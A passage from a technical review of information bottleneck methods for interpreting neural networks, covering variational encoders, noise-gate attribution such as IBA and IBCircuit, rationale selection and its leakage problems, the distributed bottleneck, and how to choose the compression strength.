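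On MNIST with a two-dimensional Z and β = 0.4, the method put the images of each digit into a separate, very tight cluster. With β = 0, the same network also separated the digits but spread the images of each one over a wide area. The method takes extra computation because the number of distances grows with the square of the batch size. Kolchinsky and colleagues used batches of 1,000 for the compression term and 128 for the prediction term.

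### Training only the decoder

Both methods still estimate two information terms and subtract one from the other, with separate errors in each. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach*, avoid this by using the formula for the best encoder that Tishby and colleagues derived. Given a decoder and a distribution of codes, the formula determines the encoder, so there is no need to train one. Substituting it into the objective leaves a problem in the decoder and the distribution of codes. Chen and colleagues then fix that distribution to a simple one, such as a standard normal, and let the decoder absorb whatever transformation of the codes would be needed. In the present notation, the remaining problem is to minimise

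−Eₓ log E_z exp( (1/β) E[ log q(y|z) | x ] ),

with z drawn from the fixed distribution. Each training step samples inputs, targets and codes, evaluates this expression on the samples and updates the decoder. They prove that the minimum approaches the true optimum as the samples grow, given a large enough network. On two small problems with known answers, the estimated curves moved towards the correct ones as the sample size rose from 32 to 128. On MNIST, the estimated points lay almost on the theoretical curve, while VIB's gave only a rough approximation.

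The MNIST comparison is less impressive than it looks because the calculation never uses the pixels. The expression depends on an input x only through the probabilities of its targets, and each MNIST image has one definite label. The method therefore found the best possible curve without learning to encode an image. Encoding a new input would require its target probabilities. When Y is a class drawn from the output of the network under study, those probabilities are available, and the method could supply a benchmark for an encoder trained on activations. It would not replace that encoder, because it does not learn how to compute Z from the activations.

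### Changing what counts as a good prediction

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (Kamatsuka and Yoshida, 2026) keeps I(X;Z) as the compression term but replaces I(Z;Y) with the amount by which knowing Z lowers a decision-maker's minimum expected loss. If the decision is a probability forecast of Y and the loss is −log of the probability given to the actual outcome, this reduction equals I(Z;Y), so the ordinary bottleneck is a special case. With squared error, it is the reduction in the variance of Y. The best encoder has the same form as before, but the chosen loss replaces the divergence in the exponent.

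The choice of loss can change the code. In Kamatsuka and Yoshida's numerical example, X and Y each have three values and Z has two. At the same I(X;Z) of about 0.25 nats, the ordinary bottleneck assigns the first code to the three inputs with probabilities 0.20, 0.96 and 0.78. With squared error, the probabilities are 0.34, 0.99 and 0.94. For interpretation, the loss is therefore another choice in defining which differences are relevant. Kamatsuka and Yoshida do not train a neural encoder. Their method so far requires a known table of probabilities, and its algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

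### How training fails

Z can collapse to the reference distribution. The encoder then gives every input a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, the rate falls to almost zero, and the decoder outputs the overall frequencies of the targets. At that point the gradient of the rate is also zero, so a small compression gradient doesn't show that training has succeeded. Tran (2026), in *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics*, gives a similar warning for another measure of compression. One can check for collapse by comparing the held-out cross-entropy with H(Y), the loss from always forecasting the overall frequencies. If the two are equal, the next step is to train again with β at zero. If the second run predicts well, compression was too strong or began too early. Poor predictions suggest a problem with the encoder or decoder, or too little information about Y in X.

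Too much noise at the start can have a similar effect by obscuring the signal the decoder learns from, so Kolchinsky and colleagues recommend a small initial variance. Alemi and colleagues added −5 to the input of the softplus function in their MNIST runs, which gives initial standard deviations of about 0.007. But for the ImageNet activations they started with standard deviations near 1, so there is no universal setting.

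If the decoder is too weak, Z may contain information about Y that the decoder can't extract. The loss doesn't reward keeping this information, so further training may remove it. To test for this, one can freeze the encoder and train a larger decoder on its codes. H(Y|Z) stays fixed, so any fall in held-out cross-entropy measures how much the larger decoder has narrowed the gap between the cross-entropy and H(Y|Z). If the fall is substantial, the encoder needs retraining too, because it adapted to the weak decoder. If the larger decoder makes no difference, comparing it with a predictor trained directly on X will show how much predictive information Z has lost. A logistic regression is not necessarily too weak, since a flexible encoder can often arrange its codes to suit even a linear decoder.

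When β is very small, the standard deviations may shrink towards zero. Alemi and colleagues observed this on MNIST, where the network became almost deterministic and overfitted. Each tenfold reduction in σ adds about 3.3 bits per dimension to the rate, so the rate can reach thousands of bits for a label that can be specified in ten. The signs are standard deviations close to zero and a rate that keeps rising while the held-out cross-entropy stays level or gets worse. Another check is to train on randomly assigned labels, from which there is nothing general to learn. If the encoder memorises them, its compression is too weak to matter. In Fischer's experiments, ordinary networks began to memorise such labels after about 40 epochs (passes through the data), whereas neither kind of bottleneck model learned them in 100 epochs at any tested β of about 0.007 or more.

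The encoder may leave some dimensions of Z unused, giving them a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 for every input. This is harmless if predicting the target takes fewer dimensions than the researcher provided. To check this, the researcher can average the rate separately for each dimension, count the active ones, and train again with only that many. If the held-out cross-entropy stays the same, the other dimensions were unnecessary.

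A high rate does not prove that a dimension is in use, though. A dimension with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for every input has a rate of 2.08 bits but carries no information. This case can be detected by measuring how much the mean and standard deviation vary between inputs. A dimension can also carry information about X that the decoder ignores. Shuffling the dimension's values between inputs and measuring the change in cross-entropy tests for this.

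## Limiting the information that passes through parts of a trained network

A VIB encoder mixes a layer's activations into new coordinates, so a researcher still has to work out which parts of the network supplied the information in Z. Another approach keeps the network's own coordinates and learns how much noise it can add to each activation before predictions get worse. Z then has as many entries as X, and all the compression comes from the noise. The noise levels show where in the network the predictive information is. They are easier to interpret than a new vector, but they reveal less about what the information is.

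### The noise gate

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, used this approach to explain image classifiers, and called it information bottleneck attribution (IBA). They freeze the classifier and insert gates at one of its middle layers. For a single activation F, which is one entry of X, the gate outputs

Z = λF + (1−λ)ε.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and ε is Gaussian noise with the mean μ and variance σ² that this activation has over many images. When λ is 1 the activation passes unchanged, and when λ is 0 the later layers receive only noise.

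The cost of a gate is its rate, the same upper bound on I(X;Z) as in VIB, with a Gaussian of mean μ and variance σ² as the reference distribution. Let d be the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations. In those units Z has a mean of λd and a standard deviation of 1−λ, so the cost in nats is

−ln(1−λ) + ½ [ (1−λ)² − 1 + λ²d² ].

For an activation two standard deviations from its mean, with λ = 0.5, this gives 0.693 + ½ (0.25 − 1 + 1) = 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits. The amount of information is above zero even for an activation exactly at its mean, because one can infer from the narrower noise that the activation is close to average. It is zero at λ = 0 and grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

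The training loss is the classifier's cross-entropy with the gates in place, plus β times the sum of the penalties. The rest of the frozen classifier acts as the decoder, whereas VIB trains a new decoder, which may extract information that the network would not have used.

In the per-sample version, Schulz and colleagues fit a separate set of gates to each image. Every gate starts almost open, at λ = 0.993. They make ten copies of the image with different noise, take ten gradient steps, and blur the gates slightly so that neighbouring positions get similar values. They then add up the information penalties for all the activations at each position to get a heatmap, and enlarge it to the size of the image. The readout version trains a small network on the whole training set to predict the gates from activations at several depths. It produces a heatmap for a new image in one pass, but Schulz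 and colleagues recommend the per-sample version because it scored better.

### What a score of zero guarantees

Because the estimate of how much information a region passes to the later layers is an upper bound, a region whose estimate is zero passes none. If the classifier still gives the correct class, that region was not necessary for the classification. This guarantee, which most heatmap methods lack, holds only under certain conditions.

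If the noise makes the prediction fail, a blank region in the heatmap is no evidence of what the network needs. Setting β to 100/k, where k is the number of activations in the layer, cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 76.0 to 42.7 per cent.

The network may also use a region that the prediction doesn't need. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs. Either one is enough for the class "dog", so the gates may cover one of them with noise, even though the ordinary classifier responds to both. *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore reverses the search, looking for the smallest set of activations whose replacement by noise destroys the prediction. On one chest X-ray, the original method marked two regions that had the highest severity score, which were enough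 for the prediction. The inverse version marked every region with that score and one milder region.

A pixel under a blank part of the heatmap may still have affected an activation that kept its information, because each activation in a middle layer depends on a patch of pixels and neighbouring patches overlap. Moving the gates to an earlier layer reduces this problem but makes the estimate of information less accurate. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) explain that the reference distribution treats all activations as independent, which overestimates the information more severely in early layers. In their example photograph, a broom disappeared from the heatmap as they moved the gates towards the input. To solve this, they first find gates for a deep layer, then search for noise on the pixels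 that produces the same distribution of activations there as those gates do, and use the result to fit gates on the pixels themselves.

Schulz and colleagues fitted the per-sample gates to the correct label of each image, but explaining the network's own decisions requires using its own output as the target. With β at 1/k, the accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 76.0 to 100 per cent because the noise removed the evidence for competing classes. For the roughly one quarter of images that the network originally misclassified, the heatmap therefore shows what information would have been enough for the correct answer.

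Schulz and colleagues consider it an advantage that their scores are in bits, because the scores can then be compared across images and models. But the published amounts may be wrong by a constant factor. At the starting value of λ, the formula above gives an average of 5.00 nats per activation, since the average of d² is 1 by definition, but the paper reports 2.50.

### How the heatmaps performed

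Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten baselines on ResNet-50 and an older classifier, VGG-16. In the degradation test, they replaced small tiles of the image with a constant, first starting from the most relevant tile and then from the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the classifier's score. In the localisation test, they counted how many of the most relevant pixels fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Some of the results are below, and higher scores are better.

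| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Localisation, ResNet-50 | Localisation, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, per-sample (β = 10/k) | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, readout | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The narrow lead on degradation is weak evidence, because Schulz and colleagues tuned their own method's settings on that test but used the developers' suggested settings for the other methods. (With larger tiles, Guided Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on ResNet-50.) The lead in localisation is much larger, at 0.152 over the best competitor on both networks. But localisation measures how well a heatmap matches people's judgement of where the object is. If a classifier recognised trains by their tracks, an accurate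 heatmap would score badly. Schulz and colleagues also ran a more basic check of whether the heatmaps depend on the network at all. Their method's heatmaps changed substantially when they randomised the weights of the network's last layer, whereas those of some older methods hardly changed even when much of the network was randomised.

Later comparisons mostly favour IBA, but by smaller margins. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested methods in controlled settings where the relevant features are known. IBA passed and was the most faithful of three similar methods, though the test of these three covered only features that count in favour of the prediction. On chest X-rays, Khakzar and colleagues measured the overlap between heatmaps and boxes drawn by experts, as the shared area divided by the total area. IBA and a plain gradient, the simplest baseline, both scored 0.114. Grad-CAM scored 0.077, and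 a version of IBA that combined heatmaps from several layers scored 0.189.

The method also works outside image classification. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applied it to text, scoring each token by adding up the information let through from its activations. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, put gates into CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They had no class labels, so they made the image gates keep information about the caption and the text gates keep information about the image. Their heatmaps for chest X-rays overlapped boxes drawn by experts by 22.6 per cent, against 21.7 per cent for the best of five other methods. The difference was clearer when they removed the highest-scoring parts of the X-rays and retrained the model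 on the rest, which raised its loss by 38.7 per cent, compared with 25.5 per cent for the next best method. They warn that different settings produce different heatmaps.

### Gates on attention heads and connections

In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) applied noise gates to the components of a language model instead of to positions in an image. They wanted to find circuits, small sets of components that are enough to perform a given task. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One task was to identify an indirect object. For example, the model should predict "Ann" after "When Ann and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". The other task, Greater-Than, was to complete a range of years such as "from 1741 to 17" with a number above 41. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for each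 task.

In the node version of IBCircuit, every attention head has one gate, which mixes the head's output with noise. The edge version is finer. Each component of a transformer receives the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so Bian and colleagues gate each term of the sum separately:

input to component i = Σⱼ [ λⱼᵢ hⱼ + (1−λⱼᵢ) εⱼ ],

where hⱼ is the output of an earlier component j. One component can therefore send a clean signal to some later components and noise to others. The mean and variance of the noise come from the model's activations on the current batch of prompts.

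All the gates train together, with the model frozen, on the loss

D(y‖y_C) + β · (1/n) Σᵢ { −ln(1−λᵢ) + ½ [ (1−λᵢ)² − 1 + λᵢ²dᵢ² ] }.

Here y is the model's original output distribution, y_C is its output distribution with the noise added, and n is the number of gates. The term in braces is the penalty for a single gate, as before. The condensed formula in the paper moves the sums inside the logarithm and the squares, which gives a different quantity. For example, if two gates are equally open and one activation is two standard deviations above its mean while the other is two below, the deviations cancel in that formula, though both gates pass information. The paper's appendix derives the term for one gate correctly, and the loss above uses the average of that term over all gates.

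After training, the researcher chooses the maximum number of components to keep and sets a threshold on λ to meet that limit. This turns the gates into a list of heads or edges. To test the list, Bian and colleagues kept the components on it and replaced the activations of the rest with activations from altered prompts, which used other names or a different starting year. Their evaluation needs these altered prompts, but training does not, which they consider an advantage over earlier methods.

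On the indirect-object task, the node version of IBCircuit recovered the known circuit better than three baselines. It also needed fewer heads to preserve the model's preference for the correct name, although the other methods did better for circuits of more than 90 heads. On Greater-Than, it recovered the known circuit less well than ACDC, an earlier method that removes connections one at a time and measures the effect. ACDC also gave better results for circuits of fewer than about 70 heads. Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder for their method because it has many correct answers. This explanation is not fully convincing, because the gates learn from the model's whole output distribution, and the edge version did better than ACDC on the same task.

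They also ran the edge version on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and, by their count, 2,235,025 edges. With 30,000 to 70,000 edges left (about 1 to 3 per cent), the circuits performed about as well as those from one version of edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based method, and better than those from another. The text uses the same name for both versions, so it is unclear which was which. The test shows that the gates can be trained on a larger model, but GPT-2 XL is small by current standards and the test covered only one task.

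Recovery of the indirect-object circuit got only slightly worse when the compression cost was removed from training, but much worse when the prediction term was removed. Most of the ranking on that task therefore seems to come from preserving the output under noise. The form of the cost mattered more on Greater-Than, where the circuits were clearly worse at all but the smallest sizes when Bian and colleagues replaced the cost with a penalty on the probability that a gate is open.

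### Selecting words and sentences

If the gates act on the input and can only be open or closed, Z is a readable extract. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, train two networks together. An explainer reads the document and gives each sentence j a probability θⱼ of being kept. A predictor then receives only the sentences that were drawn, called the rationale, and predicts the label. The loss is the predictor's cross-entropy plus

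β Σⱼ D( Bernoulli(θⱼ) ‖ Bernoulli(π) ),

where Bernoulli(θ) is a yes-or-no draw with probability θ of yes, and π is the share of sentences the researcher wants to keep. With π = 0.2, keeping a sentence for certain costs log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits and dropping it for certain costs 0.32 bits. Leaving it to chance at 20 per cent costs nothing.

This controls the length of rationales well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, a target of π = 0.2 gave rationales containing 22 per cent of the sentences, while a more conventional length penalty with the same target gave only 4 per cent. On FEVER, which tests checking claims against documents, the predictor scored 84.7 with the rationale and 89.5 with the full text. Adding human-marked rationales for a quarter of the training examples raised the score with the rationale to 88.8.

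Since the predictor never receives the rest of the document, its answer can't depend directly on what was left out. But this is a property of a new pair of networks and doesn't explain an existing one. VIBI, which Bang, Xie and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the bottleneck to explain an existing classifier. Paranjape and colleagues object that VIBI lacks a sparse reference distribution like theirs, and so can't control how much of the input it selects.

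### When the selection gives away the answer

A predictor can use both the content of the selected parts and their positions. Suppose the explainer classifies a film review as favourable or unfavourable, then keeps only the first word if it is favourable and only the last word if it isn't. The predictor can be right every time by using only the kept word's position. The two words might be "the" and "it", which would tell a person nothing about why the review was classified that way.

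Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this happens in practice. They trained L2X, a popular selection method, to keep a single pixel of each MNIST digit, and its predictor reached 96.0 per cent accuracy. One pixel's value contains very little information about a digit, but the choice among 784 positions can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten classes requires at most 3.3. They also proved that when the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for this kind of method selects at most one feature per input.

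In a related failure, the explainer omits a feature that determines which other features matter. Suppose a blood test determines whether a doctor should look at a heart scan or a chest X-ray. The explainer can use the test result to choose an image, then pass only that image to the predictor, which infers the result from which image it receives.

The bottleneck penalty does not prevent any of this, and can even encourage it. Suppose a review has five sentences, one of which, at a random position, contains the verdict, and let π be 0.2. An explainer that always keeps the verdict sentence, and keeps each of the others with probability π, incurs a penalty of 2.32 bits. Another explainer could encode the verdict by keeping the first sentence if the review is favourable and dropping it if not, again keeping each of the others with probability π. If both verdicts are equally common, its average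 penalty is only 1.32 bits, and its predictor is just as accurate. Paranjape and colleagues found that their rationales agreed with human ones better than those of competing methods did, which suggests that their explainer was not merely encoding the answer in its choice of sentences, although the positions of the kept sentences could still have supplied part of it.

Jethani and colleagues propose testing selections with a separate predictor, EVAL-X, which they train on random subsets of the features. The subsets are chosen independently of the input, so the positions of the selected words carry no information during training, and the predictor has to learn from the words themselves. In the film example, its accuracy would fall to about chance on the selections that encode the answer in word position. Training a new predictor on those selections would not expose the problem, because it could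 learn the same code. Their selection method, REAL-X, uses a predictor like EVAL-X while training the explainer, so that using such a code does not improve the explainer's training score.

Even then, the explainer has access to the whole input. Given a review with as much praise as criticism and a sarcastic ending, it can infer from the ending that the verdict is negative and select a critical word to match. A predictor that uses only the word's meaning would then answer correctly, even though the ending determined the verdict. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) addresses such leaks with a method that selects features step by step, without access to the full set, so the choice of the next feature can't reveal anything about features it has not yet selected.

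Noise gates on a frozen network are less likely to reveal the answer through their pattern, because the later layers can't learn to decode it. The gates in the per-sample version of IBA still add information about the answer, since they depend on the image and the label, and the rise in accuracy to 100 per cent is evidence of this. IBCircuit avoids the problem by using the same gates for every prompt in a task, so their pattern cannot indicate the answer to any one prompt.

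### Whether noise takes the network outside its normal range

A network trained on clean activations may behave strangely when it receives noisy ones. Its prediction could then fail because the later layers receive abnormal input rather than because information is missing. Schulz and colleagues tried to limit this problem by giving the noise the same mean and variance as the activation it replaces, and by scaling down the signal as the noise increases.

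The match is exact only when a gate is fully closed. With a constant λ of 0.5, the variance of Z over many inputs is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 times the original, so its standard deviation falls to 71 per cent of the original. Schulz and colleagues note that when λ varies with the input, even the mean may shift. Independent noise also destroys the correlations between activations, so each value may be ordinary on its own even though the network would never compute that combination.

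Paranjape and colleagues and Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on incomplete inputs. This removes the mismatch but replaces the network one wanted to study. Bian and colleagues keep the original network and train with noise, but test the final circuit by substituting activations from altered prompts. Each substituted value is then one the model itself produces, although mixing activations from two prompts can still create unusual combinations.

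If a network makes the same prediction after noise is added to some of its activations, the prediction did not depend on their exact values, even if the noise was unnatural. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the unnatural noise rather than the missing information, so the test is worth repeating with real activations from other inputs.

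## Giving each input its own encoder

Training a predictor with noise from the start avoids feeding abnormal values to a finished network. The distributed information bottleneck does this with a separate noisy encoder for each input feature, so a researcher can measure how much information the predictor takes from each one. The idea comes from communications, where several cameras, for example, may have to compress their recordings independently before sending them to one receiver. Engineers still use it there, as in *Distributed Information Bottleneck Theory for Multi-Modal Task-Aware Semantic Communication* (2025). Murphy and Bassett turned it into a method of interpretation in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems* (2022) by treating the features of a single input as the separate sources.

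### One encoder per feature and a joint decoder

Suppose X consists of N features, X₁ to X_N. Encoder i receives only Xᵢ and outputs a code Zᵢ. A single decoder receives all the codes and predicts Y. The ideal objective is to

maximise I(Z₁,…,Z_N; Y) − β Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Zᵢ),

and the loss that Murphy and Bassett minimise is the VIB loss with one rate for each feature:

J = E[ −log q(y|z₁,…,z_N) ] + β Σᵢ E[ D( p(zᵢ|xᵢ) ‖ r(zᵢ) ) ].

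The decoder can be any network, so the features can interact in arbitrarily complex ways. Additive models, a common kind of interpretable model, instead compute a separate effect for each feature and add up the effects. Each encoder can also be complex, but it can't combine features.

This last restriction matters because an encoder that receives the whole input can compute the answer before compressing anything. Let Y be 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1 (the XOR function). A single encoder can compute Y and transmit only that one bit, which doesn't show how Y depends on the inputs. Separate encoders have to transmit both input bits. Murphy and Bassett compared the two designs on seven black-and-white images, with the position in the image as X and the colour as Y. The single encoder gave almost the same curves for every image, and its information about the colour always vanished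 at β = 1. With separate encoders for the horizontal and vertical coordinates, the information about a checkerboard's colour vanished at β = 0.5, because the colour depends on one bit from each coordinate. A version with curved boundaries needed more than two bits and lost its information at a smaller β.

Separate penalties also show which part of the input the codes retain. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) points out that a single penalty on I(X;Z) generally can't control which part is retained.

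### Sweeping β in one run

Training starts with β close to zero so the predictor can learn the relationship before compression interferes. β then rises by a constant factor at each step until the codes carry no information. Murphy and Bassett (2022) raised β from 0.00002 to 2 over 50,000 or 100,000 steps in the experiments on tabular data in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*. They recorded the prediction error and the rate of each feature throughout. A single run therefore produces a series of predictors that use less and less information. On one of the smaller datasets, a run took a couple of minutes.

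Information leaves the codes during the run, so reading the record backwards gives the order in which it enters. At each level of accuracy, the record gives the number of bits that the predictor takes from each feature. The rates are only upper bounds, and Murphy and Bassett (2023) call them a rather poor estimate in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*. They trained with the rates but reported tighter estimates, which are accurate to about 0.01 bits. This precision is possible because each code usually carries no more than a bit or two.

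### An example with three bits

Let A, B and C be independent fair bits and let Y = (A and B) or C. Y is 1 in five of the eight equally likely cases, so H(Y) = 0.954 bits.

If C is 1, Y is 1. If C is 0, Y is 1 a quarter of the time, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is 0.406 bits, and subtracting it from Y's entropy of 0.954 bits gives I(C;Y) = 0.549 bits, calculated from unrounded values. If A is 1, Y is 1 three quarters of the time, which also leaves 0.811 bits. If A is 0, Y equals C, which leaves a full bit. The average is 0.906 bits, so I(A;Y) is only 0.049 bits, and I(B;Y) is the same by symmetry.

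| Bits transmitted in full | Cost, in bits | Information about Y, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 1 | 0.049 |
| C alone | 1 | 0.549 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.204 |
| C and either A or B | 2 | 0.704 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 0.954 |

We would expect C to enter first as β falls. If the encoders could only transmit a bit in full or not at all, C would be worth transmitting once β fell below 0.549. Adding both A and B would then provide another 0.406 bits of predictive information for two more transmitted bits, which is worthwhile when β is below 0.203. Transmitting only C and A is never the best choice, because A adds 0.156 bits to what C provides and B then adds another 0.25, so B is worth transmitting whenever A is. The encoders can also transmit part of a bit, which lets features begin to enter at a somewhat larger β, but C should still enter first, with A and B entering at a much smaller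 β.

Judged by their individual values, A and B would have seemed to hardly matter. The sweep evaluates each feature together with the others, so it can detect their joint contribution. But at the end of the sweep where all the information is in use, the predictor takes one bit from each of the three features, even though C is far more informative about Y. The number of bits measures how much information the predictor takes from a feature, which can differ considerably from how much the feature adds to the prediction.

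### Which values the encoder keeps apart

For a feature with more than two values, the number of bits leaves open which distinctions the code preserves. One bit about the hour of the day could separate day from night or morning from afternoon. Each encoder turns a value into a distribution over codes, so we can find out by measuring how much the distributions for two values a and b overlap. Murphy and Bassett use the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

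BC(a,b) = ∫ √( p(z|a) p(z|b) ) dz.

It is 1 if the two distributions are identical, in which case the decoder cannot tell a from b, and 0 if they don't overlap at all. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means μₐ and μ_b, it equals

exp( −(μₐ − μ_b)² / 8σ² ).

If the means are one standard deviation apart, the coefficient is 0.88, and the decoder can barely distinguish the values. At six standard deviations, the coefficient is 0.01. If the code has several dimensions with independent noise, the overall coefficient is the product of the coefficients for each dimension.

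Computing this number for every pair of values gives a square table for each feature. Suppose a feature has four equally likely values. A one-bit code might merge the first two values into one group and the last two into another, giving blocks of ones in the table and zeros elsewhere. It might instead keep all four values partly distinguishable, giving intermediate numbers throughout. The encoders often produce the second kind of table, which is harder to put into words. To avoid this, in *Surveying the space of descriptions of a composite system with machine learning*, Murphy, Zhang and Bassett (2024) train the codes further until every number in the table is close to 0 or 1. On sequences of four letters, the resulting groups corresponded to words that begin with "th" and the endings "ed" and "ing". On small sudoku boards, some of the groupings were still hard to understand.

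### Results on circuits, bicycle rentals and glass

Murphy and Bassett first tested the method on a circuit with ten binary inputs, for which they could check the answer exhaustively. The most informative input was the one that passed through the fewest logic gates to reach the output. Every subset of inputs that the sweep singled out was the most informative of its size. The later paper repeats the test with a ten-input circuit but claims only that the sweep found a majority of the best subsets, which is still a good result for one run among 1,024 subsets. On six smaller circuits, the sweep ranked the inputs in the same order as Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. In the three-bit example, the Shapley values are 0.65 bits for C and 0.15 bits each for A and B. They give the same ranking as the sweep, but they don't show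 that A and B are worth adding as a pair.

The clearest example of the tables comes from Bikeshare, a dataset for predicting the number of bicycle rentals from 12 descriptors of the date, time and weather. Murphy and Bassett examined the predictor at several total rates.

| Total rate | Main distinctions in the codes |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | Commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day; hot and cold weather |
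| 4 bits | Also morning and evening commutes; working days and other days |
| 8 to 16 bits | Nearly all the information about the hour; finer differences in temperature; winter and the warmer seasons |

With 4 bits, the predictor did about as well as additive models, whose typical error was about 100 rentals. When compression was relaxed, the error fell to 38.0, close to the 36.2 of the best unrestricted model in the comparison. So on this dataset, the method gives a readable account of the inputs with little loss of accuracy. It also had the best average scores on a wine-quality dataset and one of two hospital datasets, but it did clearly worse than the best model on the other hospital dataset and on a web-search dataset with 136 features. Some datasets also need longer descriptions. For example, classifying mice from the levels of 77 proteins required information from many proteins at once.

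The most demanding test used simulated glass under strain, in which small groups of particles suddenly rearrange. The task was to predict whether a particle was about to set off a rearrangement, using 100 measurements of how densely other particles were packed at various distances. Half of the examples were positive. For gradually cooled glass, Murphy and Bassett reached 71.8 per cent accuracy with one bit of information and 91.3 per cent with twenty bits. For rapidly cooled glass, the figures were 69.5 and 85.4 per cent. Beyond twenty bits, the predictor was about as accurate as a linear classifier that had all 100 measurements at full precision.

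The most useful single bit for the gradually cooled glass combined fractions of a bit from several measurements, mostly in the sparse region nearest the central particle. The tables showed that the two main encoders had learned simple thresholds and treated all densities below a cutoff as the same. With twenty bits, one encoder for the rapidly cooled glass in effect counted the particles in a nearby shell. A list of important features would not contain these findings, which a physicist could check against the data.

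### Separate bottlenecks inside a transformer

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) moves the bottlenecks from a model's inputs to its internal connections. The model is a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses 36 attention heads to pass information between them. Murphy gives each head its own encoder, rate and decoder, and trains the whole transformer with them. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 69.2 per cent without attention and 78.2 per cent for an ordinary transformer. Allowing about one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points over the model without attention.

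Under the strongest compression Murphy examined, only one head transmitted information. As the penalty fell, the number rose to four, then 14, and eventually all 36. The first head seemed to mark patches that belong to a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy pasted copies of a patch elsewhere in the image, and the head's code shifted further as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64. Transformers trained from three different random starting points all had such a head. The pasting test is stronger evidence than the tables alone, because the code responded to a deliberate change in the input. But the test used the simplest model in the series, and Murphy acknowledges a wide gap between such models and those that approach ordinary accuracy. Each level of compression also required training another transformer.

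### Limits

The researcher has to supply the features, and a poor choice can make a simple relationship look complicated. In one of the black-and-white images, the boundary was a slanted line, which is easy to describe in words but takes a lot of information to express through horizontal and vertical coordinates. The features also affected how Murphy and Bassett approximated the *Mona Lisa*. They got blocks when the features were the two coordinates and diamonds when the features were projections onto six axes. The choice mattered less for the glass. When they replaced the density measurements with the positions of individual particles, the most informative particles were still in the sparse bands near the centre.

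A feature can appear irrelevant because it is correlated with another. If the three-bit example had a fourth feature that was an exact copy of C, the objective would favour transmitting only one of the two. Which one would depend on chance in training, and the other would appear irrelevant. Murphy and Bassett write that redundancy is no great challenge for the method, citing the six-axis version of the painting, where the sweep settled on two axes. That is true for prediction, but when interpreting the result, a feature that receives no bits may be redundant rather than irrelevant. Repeating the sweep from several random starts, and again with the chosen feature removed, would help distinguish the two.

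Information that exists only in a combination of features is hard to assign to any one of them. When three input bits are joined by XOR gates, no two of them provide any information about the output. The sweep gave all three the same curve, and predictive information grew slowly until the codes held a lot of information about each input. This pattern is a useful sign of interaction, but the information assigned to each feature is then part of a joint total and has no meaning on its own. Such features also enter late, so a researcher who examines only the first few bits of information will miss them.

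The tables also don't show how the decoder uses the distinctions. Murphy and Bassett warn that the tables are easy to over-interpret, because readers can't conclude from them that changing a feature from one value to another would change the output in a particular way. The sweep also isn't guaranteed to find the best codes. For the sudoku boards and letter sequences, Murphy and colleagues had to run a separate optimisation for each amount of information.

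None of these experiments explains an existing neural network, which is their main limitation for studying such networks. Each describes a new predictor trained on the data, and Murphy's transformers are new networks too. To study a trained classifier, one could keep its input features and use its output as the target Y, though a summary of the input doesn't show how the classifier computes its answer. One could also give each activation in a layer its own encoder. But a layer of 4,096 activations would need about thirty times as many encoders as the largest table here, and a single activation may not be a meaningful unit the way an hour or a temperature is.

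## Deciding how strongly to compress

Every encoder described so far has a setting that limits how much information Z can hold. This is β for most encoders, and the size of the codebook for those that output an entry from one, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' encoder does. The setting affects what a researcher would conclude. The bicycle-rental predictor clearly separated working days from other days with 4 bits, but not with 2. Someone who had trained only the 2-bit version could have reported that working days make no difference.

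With a single encoder, we also can't tell why Z lacks a distinction. The objective at that β may favor dropping it, or training may have stopped at a poor solution. Training encoders over a range of β, several times at each value, helps distinguish these causes. We can predict some of the results from the joint distribution of X and Y, including the β at which Z first holds any information.

### The threshold above which Z is empty

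The best Z is a constant whenever β is above 1, and often for smaller values too. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, call a dataset learnable at a given β if some Z scores better than a constant. A constant scores zero, so some Z must satisfy

I(Z;Y) / I(X;Z) > β.

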